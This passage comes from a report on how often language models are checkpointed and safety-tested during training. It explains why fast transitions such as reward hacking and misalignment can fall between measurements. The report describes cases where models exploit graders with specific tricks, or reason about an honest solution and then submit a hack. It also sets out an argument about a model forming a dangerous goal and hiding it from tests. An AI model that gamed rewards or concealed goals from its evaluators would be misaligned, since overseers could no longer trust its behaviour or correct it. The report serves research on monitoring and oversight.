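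| Most of the change in reward hacking (Hu and colleagues) | Up to 64 | 0.92 million tokens | Up to 59 million tokens |

The documents claiming that Claude cheats contained 149.9 million tokens, and the models were trained on them for three passes, or about 490 steps. The hacking rate peaked about 40% of the way through the first pass. If Hu and colleagues had tested the models only after each full pass, their first measurement would have come near step 163, about 100 steps after the peak.

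## How often models in training are saved and tested

During training, developers measure a model in four main ways, at intervals that range from a single step to several months:

| Measurement | Typical interval | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every step | Loss or average reward, and in reinforcement learning the rollouts |
| Automatic tests on the running model | Around 1,000 steps in pretraining | Scores on a fixed set of tasks |
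| Saved checkpoints | Minutes to hours | Weights that researchers can test later |
| Full safety evaluations | A few times per model | Dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour |

Unlike saved checkpoints and tests, training logs cover every step, but in pretraining they contain little about behaviour because the model doesn't generate text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates hundreds of rollouts per step. Developers who keep the rollouts can later count a behaviour that nobody was looking for at the time.

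### Tests on the running model

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes unusually complete records of its training runs. *OLMo* (2024), its report on the first OLMo models, describes automatic tests run every 1,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. The developers used the results to choose the architecture, learning rate and data mixture. The eight core tasks measured common-sense reasoning, so these tests would not have detected most kinds of unwanted behaviour.

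The report also shows that accuracy on many tasks jumped over the last 1,000 steps, while the developers lowered the learning rate to zero. They measured accuracy before and after these steps but not during them, so the published curves don't show whether the improvement took 1,000 steps or far fewer.

A test can also be too hard to show progress. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters showed no improvement on the main set of tests after 100 billion tokens. The developers built an easier set for small models, which includes a continuous measure of how well the model predicts the text of the correct answer.

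### Published checkpoints

Most research on transitions in pretraining relies on checkpoints that developers have made public:

| Model | Steps with a published checkpoint | Tokens between later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all sizes | 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| OLMo 7B | Every 1,000 | About 4 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B, early training | Every 1,000 from 0 to 36,000 | 2.1 billion |
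| OLMo 3 7B, first stage | Every 1,000 | 4.2 billion |
| Apertus-8B | First at 50,000, then about every 50,000 | 210 billion, later 420 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct, reinforcement learning | Every 60 from 60 to 360 | Not applicable |

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the densest early schedule of these, with 11 checkpoints in the first 512 steps. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses the extra series for OLMo 2 1B, which has 37 checkpoints but only one in the first 512 steps, at step 0.

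The same number of steps can cover different amounts of text, even within one model family. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists step 1,000 of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at about 8.4 billion tokens, twice as many as for the 7-billion-parameter version. In Apertus-8B, the tokens per step doubled during training, so the later checkpoints are twice as far apart in tokens.

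The early gaps limit what researchers can study. Aoyama and colleagues used Pythia to study induction heads because the first trained OLMo checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably comes after the heads have formed. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues had the same problem when studying word forms, such as "books" instead of "book" after "I love", in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). In Pythia, the probability of the correct form began to rise before 100 million tokens (about step 48). OLMo 3 7B reaches 100 million tokens near step 24, but has no public checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000.

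*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on models saved on two of these schedules. It looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". The test compared the model's internal activity when it continued texts about a character with the trait and texts about a character without it. In OLMo 3 7B, the test produced no "evil" vector at step 1,000, when the model's text was incoherent, or at step 2,000, when its text didn't express the trait. It produced one at step 3,000, and adding that vector to the model's activity made its answers measurably more evil.

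In Apertus-8B, the vector was already detectable at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, so the test gives only an upper limit on when it formed. In the other model, the test narrows the time to a window of 4.2 billion tokens. Even there, the vector may have formed earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text.

### Fewer published than saved

The public schedules understate how often developers save their models. When Pythia came out, Biderman and colleagues counted the public checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each of several other families, and found 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for Meta's OPT. But in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) had already followed six OPT models through training, including the largest, using intermediate checkpoints from the developers.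 *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes its public releases as "major intermediate checkpoints" and the model from each stage of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining).

A series of checkpoints also doesn't always end with the released model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) explains that the developers of OLMo 2 7B and 13B trained several versions on different orderings of the data late in pretraining, then merged them. The merged weights didn't appear at any step of any run, so testing one version throughout its training could miss a change caused by merging.

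### Spacing that grows with the run

If transitions are more common early in training, evenly spaced checkpoints waste storage later on. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, instead let the interval grow in proportion to the progress of the run. They trained small models for 1 million steps, starting with 100 steps between checkpoints and ending with 25,000. At step $t$, the interval is

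$$s(t) = 100 + \frac{25{,}000-100}{1{,}000{,}000}\,t = 100 + 0.0249\,t$$

The number of checkpoints per step is $1/s(t)$. Adding this up from the start and solving for the step of the $n$th checkpoint gives

$$t_n = \frac{100}{0.0249}\left(e^{0.0249\,n}-1\right) \approx 4{,}016\left(e^{0.0249\,n}-1\right)$$

The first checkpoints after step 0 are at steps 101 and 205, and the last is at step 981,536. Checkpoints are about 200 steps apart at step 4,000 and about 2,600 apart at step 100,000. There are about seven between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where Pythia has none.

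The schedule has 222 checkpoints per run. If they were evenly spaced, the first one after the start would come at about step 4,500. By step 1,000, Chang and colleagues' models had already gone from repeating "the" and commas to repeating short phrases such as "of the first".

Late in the run, the interval between checkpoints is about 2.5% of the current step number. This spacing works well for placing a change on a logarithmic axis, but it leaves wide gaps in steps. Near step 800,000, for example, a change could take 20,000 steps and still fall between two checkpoints. But each step contained only 32,768 tokens, so even the last interval of 25,000 steps covers about 0.8 billion tokens, a fifth of the interval in OLMo.

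### What it costs to save every step

A common rule of thumb is that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter at low precision, four hold a more precise copy, and two hold its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it). The optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, uses the other eight to store running averages of the gradient and its square, at four bytes each.

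The Allen Institute's training software, described in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), saves only the precise weights and the two averages in each checkpoint, at 12 bytes per parameter. It reconstructs the low-precision weights when it loads the checkpoint. One checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes (TB).

Researchers who only want to test a model's behaviour need even less, because they can leave out the optimiser's averages and store the weights at two bytes each. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 1.41 million steps, like OLMo 3 7B, the totals are:

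| What is saved | One checkpoint | Every 1,000 steps | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in memory, 16 bytes per parameter | 112 GB | 158 TB | 158,000 TB |
| Enough to resume training, 12 bytes | 84 GB | 119 TB | 119,000 TB |
| Weights only, 2 bytes | 14 GB | 20 TB | 20,000 TB |

Saving every step of a long pretraining run is impractical, but saving weights ten times as often as OLMo 3 does would take only 200 TB. Reinforcement learning takes far less storage because the runs are much shorter. Saving the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 360 steps takes about 5 TB. In fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, each checkpoint can be smaller because it only has to contain the adapter.

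Some ways of reducing storage make checkpoints less useful for studying transitions. *LayerCheck* (Sun, 2026) saves different layers of a model at different times during post-training, which reduces the total size of the checkpoints by up to 22.6 times. After a failure, training can resume from the latest saved copy of each layer, but this combined model mixes weights from different steps. If the model's behaviour changed between those steps, the combined model might not behave as the real model did at any of them.

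### Saving to recover from failures

The main reason developers save checkpoints is to avoid losing work when hardware fails, and they usually choose the interval in minutes. Suppose each save delays training by a time $\delta$ and failures happen every $M$ hours on average. With an interval $T$, the share of time lost is about

$$\frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first term accounts for the time spent saving. The second accounts for the work that must be repeated, since a failure destroys half an interval of progress on average. The total is smallest at $T = \sqrt{2\delta M}$.

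*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies this formula to a pretraining run on 504 graphics processors, which failed every 56.2 hours on average. Each save took between 18 and 31.7 seconds, so the best interval was between 45 and 60 minutes. The developers saved every 2.2 hours at first and every 81.5 minutes later. Saving less often than the formula recommends made little difference in the later phase, when their schedule lost 1.82% of the time and the best possible one would have lost 1.72%. For Ling-1T, a model with 1 trillion parameters, the developers derived the same formula in different units and saved every 48 minutes, according to *Every Activation Boosted* (2025).

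The number of steps in 48 minutes depends on the kind of training. If a pretraining step takes 5 seconds, 48 minutes covers 576 steps. The reinforcement-learning runs on factory puzzles took about three days per 1,000 steps, so they would complete about 11 steps in that time.

Larger clusters fail more often, which makes shorter intervals between checkpoints worthwhile. *Checkmate* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose training run used about 16,000 processors and had 419 failures. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would waste 4,096 processor-hours on average. *Checkmate* argues for saving at every step and proposes doing so by copying gradients over the network.

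Other systems reduce the overhead of frequent saving by keeping recent copies in memory. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stores small records of recent changes in the training machines' memory and sends complete checkpoints to permanent storage separately. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how the company backs up checkpoints to memory and local disks. A developer with such a system may briefly have a copy from almost every step. But memory is limited, so new copies replace old ones, and researchers can't go back to the old ones unless someone has moved them to permanent storage.

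### What it costs to test

Testing can be a tighter limit than storage. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary evaluation of one OLMo 3 7B checkpoint takes about an hour, because the model has to write out its answers. At that speed, testing all 1,414 checkpoints one after another would take 59 days, and testing the model after every step would take 161 years.

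Liu and colleagues instead use a probe, a small network that predicts from the model's internal activity on a question how likely the model is to answer correctly. This takes about 3 minutes per checkpoint, or about three days for all 1,414. They scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. At one pretraining checkpoint, their best probe averaged 0.79, and a prediction based on the model's loss averaged 0.58.

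A probe trained on early checkpoints also worked on later ones, so developers could use it often and run the full evaluation only when its prediction changes. This method is less promising for behaviour that hasn't appeared yet, because the probe has to be trained on examples of both success and failure. Before the first reward hack, for instance, there are no examples of hacking.

### What triggers a safety evaluation

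Safety evaluations cost more than ordinary benchmarks, partly because in some of them experts spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model. Leading developers have therefore written rules about when to run them. These rules change often, so the details below apply only to the versions named.

Early rules for when to test models relied mostly on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required them after every fourfold increase, including during training, and also every three months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for evaluations after every sixfold increase and after every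 three months of progress in fine-tuning.

These intervals can span hundreds of thousands of steps or more. If the batch size and algorithm don't change, compute within a run grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the last test came at the end of a 1.41-million-step run, the previous one would come near step 353,000 under a fourfold rule, or near step 707,000 under a twofold rule. A short reinforcement-learning run might add too little compute to trigger a test. The time-based rules partly make up for this, but at the speed of the puzzle experiments, three months is about 30,000 steps.

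Later versions of these policies based testing more on capability and release. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky subjects, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and related methods. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially advance its capabilities. It distinguishes automated tests, which take few enough resources to run often, from deeper investigations.

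In the system cards they publish with new models, the companies report testing intermediate versions. OpenAI's February 2025 card for GPT-4.5 reports automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training, on early post-trained checkpoints and on the final model. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same month, lists six tested versions, from an early one with little fine-tuning to the released model. Neither card gives the number of steps between tests.

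Such tests can catch problems early enough to fix them. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes early versions that readily followed harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model. The company found that it had accidentally left out fine-tuning data meant to prevent this, and the final models were much less compliant.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes a similar distinction between light and full testing. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model that may pose systemic risks. They must also run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" during the model's development and use. Developers choose these points, which can depend on factors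 such as time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They must justify their choices in the safety framework they give the EU's AI Office.

None of these rules sets a maximum number of training steps between tests. In the frameworks and system cards described here, companies also don't disclose how often they save checkpoints or run automated safety tests during training. Outsiders can't tell whether successive safety tests of leading commercial models are 50 or 50,000 steps apart.

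## Which transitions could fall between two measurements

Developers can miss a transition in progress if it takes fewer steps than the interval between their measurements. This can happen even with a change that takes tens of thousands of steps, while developers who test every few steps can observe a 30-step change several times as it happens.

### Widths beside real intervals

The table compares ten transitions with real measurement intervals, most of them from the same experiment as the transition. The interval for grokking is the 1,000 steps between OLMo's automatic tests. For the two changes in reinforcement learning, the intervals come from other reinforcement learning runs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained coding models for 500 steps and tested them every 25. The public checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OLMo 2 7B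 Instruct are 60 steps apart.

| Change | Delay (steps) | Width (steps) | What the width covers | Contents of one step | Interval (steps) | Width ÷ interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning, small language models | About 2,400 | About 2,400 | Over 75% of the change | 1.05 million tokens | 50 | 48 |
| Best induction head, Pythia 1B | About 390 | Under 490 | Selectivity from below 50 to 125 | 2.1 million tokens | 488 | At most 1 |
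| Subject-verb agreement, Pythia 1B | About 64 | Up to 1,900 | Accuracy from 50% to over 90% | 2.1 million tokens | 1,000 | Up to 1.9 |
| Attention sinks, OLMo 1B | About 56,000 | Under 70,000 | 9% to 87% of the change | 2.1 million tokens | 70,000 | At most 1 |
| Grokking on addition, network without attention | About 8,000 | 3,400 | 10% to 90% | All training examples | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| Programs that simulate bouncing balls, Qwen3-4B | About 200 | Under 100 | Success from near 0 to 70% | Probably 768 rollouts | 25 | Under 4 |
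| Use of "silver", Llama 3.2-1B | 20 to 60 | About 20 | Near 0 to about half of answers | Batch of 128 | 60 | 0.33 |
| Reward hacking after training on documents about it | Under 16 | Up to 64 | Most of the change | 0.92 million tokens | 16 at first | Up to 4 |
| Misalignment, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | Up to 32 | Score gap from near 0 to 3 points | 128 examples | 4 | Up to 8 |
| Recovery from misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B, before length matching | None | Up to 5 | Steep drop in misaligned answers | 8 examples | 25 or 125 | At most 0.2 |

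The transitions that took the fewest steps come from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, where runs are also short, so they are not especially abrupt as a share of the run. The rise of "silver" took a fifth of its run, while the rise in grammar took 1.4% of Pythia's. The bouncing-ball programs and this case of grokking had a long delay and then a faster rise, but grammar took up to 30 times as long to rise as it did to start rising.

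The ratio in the last column depends as much on the interval between measurements as on the width of the change. The spread of attention sinks in OLMo may be the widest change in the table, but no measurement was taken partway through it. DeepSeek's change took at most 32 steps, but it was measured every 4 steps and could be followed closely. None of these changes has been shown to have happened in a single step, although the recovery from misalignment could have.

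### The chance that a measurement lands inside

Suppose developers test a model every $D$ steps, and a transition of width $w$ starts at a random point between two tests. The wait until the next test is equally likely to be any length from 0 to $D$. The test lands inside the transition if the wait is shorter than $w$, so the chance of at least one measurement inside is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{D}\right)$$

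Estimating how steep the rise is takes at least two readings. The second test comes $D$ steps after the first, so the chance of two or more readings is $w/D - 1$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. For a rise of 20 steps, the chances are:

| Steps between tests | At least one reading during the rise | At least two readings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 100% | 33% |
| 25 | 80% | 0% |
| 60 | 33% | 0% |
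| 100 | 20% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 0% |

If hacking rises over 20 steps and developers save a checkpoint every 60, they have a one in three chance of saving one during the rise. Repeating the run helps if the onset varies between runs by more than 60 steps. With five such runs, the chance of saving at least one checkpoint during a rise is $1-(2/3)^5$, or 87%.

The formula assumes a fixed interval and a random starting point, and either assumption can fail. For example, the interval between Pythia's early checkpoints doubles each time. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues places the onset of Pythia's induction heads near step 390, between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. For a model trained on 4.2 million tokens per step, such as OLMo 7B, it gives about step 300, well before the first trained checkpoint at step 1,000. The public checkpoints would probably still show later growth of the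 circuit. In OLMo 1B, the three heads of the final circuit may have taken until step 11,000 to form, and checkpoints every 1,000 steps would provide several measurements in that time.

Changes also seem to cluster at the start of a new stage of training, just after the data or the reward is switched. The recovery from misalignment and the change in reward hacking that Anthropic measured both came soon after such a switch. A fixed schedule tests these early steps no more often than any others. Adding a few tests at the start of each stage would take few resources, and Pythia's schedule already provides the checkpoints for this in pretraining.

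### How many samples a test needs

A test can also fall at the right step and miss the behaviour because it samples too few answers. If a model does something in a share $p$ of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Prime Intellect's model used the word "Tuesday" in about 0.16% of its stories before training. At that rate, a sample of 100 stories would have about a 15% chance of including at least one with the word, and a sample of 1,000 about an 80% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes roughly $3/p$ stories, where $p$ is the fraction of stories with the word, which is about 1,900 stories here.

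Natural hacks can be much rarer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied a model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned mathematics from another model's grades. Before training, 19 of 174,760 answers (about 0.011%) used at least one of 14 known tricks for fooling the grading model, such as answering with a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers tested their models every 10 steps on 200 answers. At the rate seen before training, a test of that size has about a 2% chance of containing even one of these tricks, and it would need about 28,000 answers for a 95% chance.

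Larger samples can detect a transition earlier, so a test is more likely to catch it partway through. Suppose the rate of hacking follows a logistic curve that takes 20 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, and the model is tested every 60 steps. The chance that a test falls within that range is 33%. A test of 300 answers will usually detect hacking at a rate of 1%, and the rise from 1% to 90% takes 31 steps, so the chance increases to 52%. A test of 3,000 answers can detect a rate of 0.1%, which lengthens the detectable rise to 41 steps and increases the chance to 69%. Each tenfold increase in sample size adds only about 10 steps.

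Testing more often is therefore a better use of the same number of answers. Testing 300 answers every 6 steps uses as many answers as testing 3,000 every 60 steps, and would measure the rise about five times. This comparison ignores the fixed overhead of setting up each test and assumes that the curve is logistic at very low rates, where few experiments have enough data to check.

### What a gap can hide

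A gap between measurements can hide a change's intermediate states, when it happened, or whether it happened at all.

Intermediate states are the easiest to miss, and an experiment by Beigi and colleagues shows that they can matter a great deal. Their coding model at first mistook one of its hacks, an object that counts as equal to anything, for a correct solution, and later used it knowingly. In between, at step 80, it wrote in its reasoning, "I'm not sure this truly counts, but I'll go with it". The researchers also asked the model to comment on a fixed set of hacks. Between steps 40 and 200, the share of comments that treated the hack as correct fell from 82% to 14%, while the share that admitted it was wrong rose from 11% to 74%. Tests at only steps 20 and 200 would have found an honest model and then one that cheated knowingly, and would have missed the stage of honest error in between.

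The date of a change gradually becomes less certain as the interval between tests grows. If developers guess that a change happened halfway between two tests, they will be wrong by a quarter of the interval on average, or 250 steps with tests every 1,000 steps. This error makes it harder to trace the change to particular training data. When two changes fall in the same interval, developers can't tell from the tests which came first, so the tests can't help them decide whether one caused the other.

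If a change lasts, the next test can still detect it, even if the change was fast and the interval between tests was long. A change can go undetected if it is temporary or if the tests don't elicit the new behaviour.

Temporary changes occur in reinforcement learning. In six runs, Lyu and colleagues first made two tricks more frequent by adding them to the fine-tuning data. In three of these runs, the model took up one trick, then 10, 20 or 130 steps later began using the other, and by step 300 had replaced the first with the second. Tests only at the start and end of the run would have missed the first trick. The model switched because the judge accepted the second trick more often. Once most answers use the first trick, an answer gains an advantage only if it succeeds more often than that trick does.

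A lasting change can also escape notice, as three fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning experiments show:

- Rao and colleagues tried a standard set of harmful requests on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. The misalignment showed up in answers to harmless questions instead.
- Schreiber and Goldstein stopped the fine-tuning of Qwen3-235B at a checkpoint that passed their ordinary test. Under adversarial prompts, this model behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned one. A DeepSeek-V3.1 model that they stopped early did no worse under such prompts than one trained on secure code.
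- Beigi and colleagues' model still knew how to hack after it had almost stopped doing so. Only random rewards removed this knowledge, which fell back to about its level in honest models within 70 steps.

In each of these cases, a test of the behaviour that changed would have found the change even long after it happened, but more frequent tests of other behaviours would have missed it.

### Could a dangerous goal arise unobserved?

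Short transitions and long intervals raise the possibility that a model could acquire a dangerous goal between two tests and that no later test would reveal it. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Training can give a model a dangerous goal in fewer steps than the measurement interval.
2. No test falls inside that change.
3. The model then hides the goal, so later tests give the same results as before.
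4. The hiding begins before the next test.
5. No other record of the run reveals the goal.

The speed is plausible, judging by how quickly misalignment rose in DeepSeek-V3.1. But that misalignment was a tendency to write harmful completions, and a goal that guides a model's behaviour across many situations might take longer to form. If such a goal does form quickly, the chance that no test happens during the change is $1-w/D$.

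The argument depends mostly on whether and when the model hides its goal. The next suitable test can find a goal that the model doesn't hide, but once the model hides it perfectly, even testing at every step would find nothing. The measurement interval therefore matters only for the time between the goal's appearance and the start of the hiding. If that time is $g$ steps, and a test during it would reveal the goal, testing every $D$ steps has a $\min(1, g/D)$ chance of catching it. For example, if $g$ is 20 and $D$ is 60, the chance is one in three. If the model hides the goal as soon as it appears, $g$ is zero and more frequent testing doesn't help.

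In these experiments, researchers timed only behaviour that the model displayed openly, such as hacking or giving harmful answers. None of the changes they timed, including those in the table, is the onset of a concealed goal, so $g$ hasn't been measured, and the widths in the table can't be used in its place. Wheaton's argument suggests that training might push against such a goal, because a model that had it but didn't yet hide it well might earn less reward. We also don't know how much effect this pressure could have in a few steps.

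Experiments on misalignment after reward hacking come closest, but they provide little data on timing. Golechha and colleagues tracked hacking throughout training, but published misalignment tests for every checkpoint of only one run. For their other runs, they chose a single checkpoint by hand, just after hacking peaked. Beigi and colleagues tested misalignment at every saved checkpoint and found that it began to rise about 45 steps after their model showed a good understanding of its grader's flaws. Both groups measured only misalignment that their tests could bring out, so their results don't show how quickly a model might learn to hide it.

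Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning leaves things out. Beigi and colleagues used direct questions to test whether a model understood how to exploit its grader, and about a third of the understanding they found was missing from its reasoning. Golechha and colleagues saw models reason about an honest solution and then submit a hack, and this happened more often when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was high. Both results weaken the assumption that a model's reasoning would reveal a hidden goal, though neither shows that a model was hiding one.

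### Logs, warning signs and reruns

Developers can do most about the last premise, that no other record reveals the goal. In reinforcement learning, they already have the model's outputs from every step. With 256 rollouts per step and checkpoints 60 steps apart, the model writes 15,360 rollouts between checkpoints. A behaviour that occurs in 0.16% of them would appear about 25 times. Deng and colleagues labelled every rollout from their 325 runs, more than 19.3 million, as correct, hacking or neither.

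This text takes little storage. In Deng and colleagues' runs, an answer could be up to 1,536 tokens long. At about four bytes per token, 256 answers of that length take up 1.6 megabytes, and 300 steps with 256 answers each take up about half a gigabyte. By comparison, a single copy of the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes.

Behaviour that appears in training can be measured at every step, but the logs cover only the training tasks. A model that hides a goal has little reason to reveal it in graded answers, and a goal that matters only in unusual situations may never come up. Pretraining produces no rollouts to log.

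If a progress measure changes $\ell$ steps before the behaviour does, and tests are $D$ steps apart, the chance that a test falls within the warning period is $\min(1, \ell/D)$. Beigi and colleagues' combined score crossed its threshold 40 steps before sustained hacking. Testing every 25 steps would always put at least one test in that period, and testing every 60 steps would do so two thirds of the time. Measures based on the model's internal activity changed 4 to 7 steps before the answers to direct questions did.

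The warning period was shorter once the model had learned to hack. Near step 180, the researchers made several copies of the model and closed two of the three loopholes for each copy. Each copy switched to the remaining loophole, and its ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of it did. If tests were run every 25 steps, one would fall within that period only 48% to 68% of the time.

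Some measures might work without advance knowledge of the behaviour. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tracked how many independent directions a model's internal activity occupies while it works on a task. If $s_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total strength, the effective number of directions is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Big)$$

The effective number of directions is 4 when four directions are equally strong, and close to 1 when a single direction dominates. Billa trained small transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, including sorting and multiplication, and saved checkpoints every 100 steps for the first 10,000. The effective number of directions dropped early in training, then recovered. On the hard tasks, the low point always came before the model reached 50% accuracy. In a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, it came about 49,000 steps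 before the model learned a test of logical deduction. The models learned the easy tasks during the drop itself, so there was no warning.

This is a weaker warning than it sounds, because in the small models the drop happened within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task. Any task that a model learned later would count as having a warning, even if the two were unrelated. A developer using the measure to watch for a dangerous change would therefore get an alarm early in every run. Billa also found that the measure doesn't predict the order in which a model learns tasks, and that it can detect a reorganisation without showing what the model is learning.

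Developers can rerun part of the training to observe a transition that fell between two checkpoints. If a behaviour is absent at step 600 and common at step 660, they can load the earlier checkpoint, train again and test at every step. They need to have saved the optimiser's averages as well as the weights. The rerun takes little computation compared with the original run. Deng and colleagues' runs with the 4-billion-parameter model used about 0.25 processor-hours per step, so 60 steps would take about 15 processor-hours. Prime Intellect ran one of its complete 100-step experiments in 30 minutes for $0.64.

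A rerun in pretraining can use the same batches in the same order, so it should follow the original run closely. In reinforcement learning, the model normally samples new rollouts, so the change may take a different form or come at a different step, as it did in Deng and colleagues' repeated runs. A reinforcement learning rerun can therefore show what the intermediate states of such a change look like, but they may differ from those in the original run.

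If developers saved checkpoints more often than they tested them, they can often date a change more precisely without rerunning the training. Rao and colleagues, for example, saved every 5 steps. If a lasting change falls between two tests 125 steps apart, testing the saved checkpoint nearest the middle shows which half contains it. Repeating this narrows its location to a 5-step interval after at most five tests.

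### Knowing what to measure

All these methods can miss changes that developers don't anticipate or notice. Searching logs or comparing checkpoints requires some idea of what to look for, and a rerun starts only after somebody notices a difference. Beigi and colleagues' score requires examples of known hacks, and Lyu and colleagues counted 14 known tricks. EleutherAI's collection of about 750 coding problems covers 26 types of exploit. These numbers are large enough for useful experiments, but a model could find a type of exploit that isn't among the known ones.

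Even with a known loophole, it can be hard to decide what to count. In Deng and colleagues' runs with the visible-examples loophole, many early programs passed only those examples because they were wrong in ways the examples didn't expose. Clear attempts to write the expected answers directly into the program were much rarer at first but eventually dominated training. Counting all programs that passed only the visible examples would have mixed the two and made the growth of the deliberate hacks harder to see.

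The weakness is less serious when developers keep logs and checkpoints, because they can apply a test invented a year later and still date a change to within one saving interval. This doesn't help if the model has already caused harm, but developers don't have to know in advance everything they will want to measure. They therefore have a reason to save more checkpoints than current tests require.

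Developers can sometimes also predict which transitions to look for. Lyu and colleagues calculated each trick's exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses per step, by multiplying how often the model used the trick before training, how often the judge accepted it, and the number of answers in a step (256). A trick that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts three quarters of the time has an exposure of 1.92. In their main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took off.

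In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first took up the trick with the highest exposure. The delay before onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Before ten further runs, the researchers recorded predictions of which trick the model would take up first and when. They named the right trick in nine runs, and all nine onsets fell within the predicted range of steps. Six of the nine came about 30% earlier than the centre of that range. With such a prediction, developers could test more often around the expected onset, so the chance of catching the rise would be much higher than $w/D$.

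The method has limits even for known tricks. Lyu and colleagues had to make the tricks artificially more common before any took off within 300 steps, and on easy problems the model never took one up, even at an exposure of 9.4. Developers could calculate exposure for a concealed goal only if they knew which outputs the goal produces and could count them before training.
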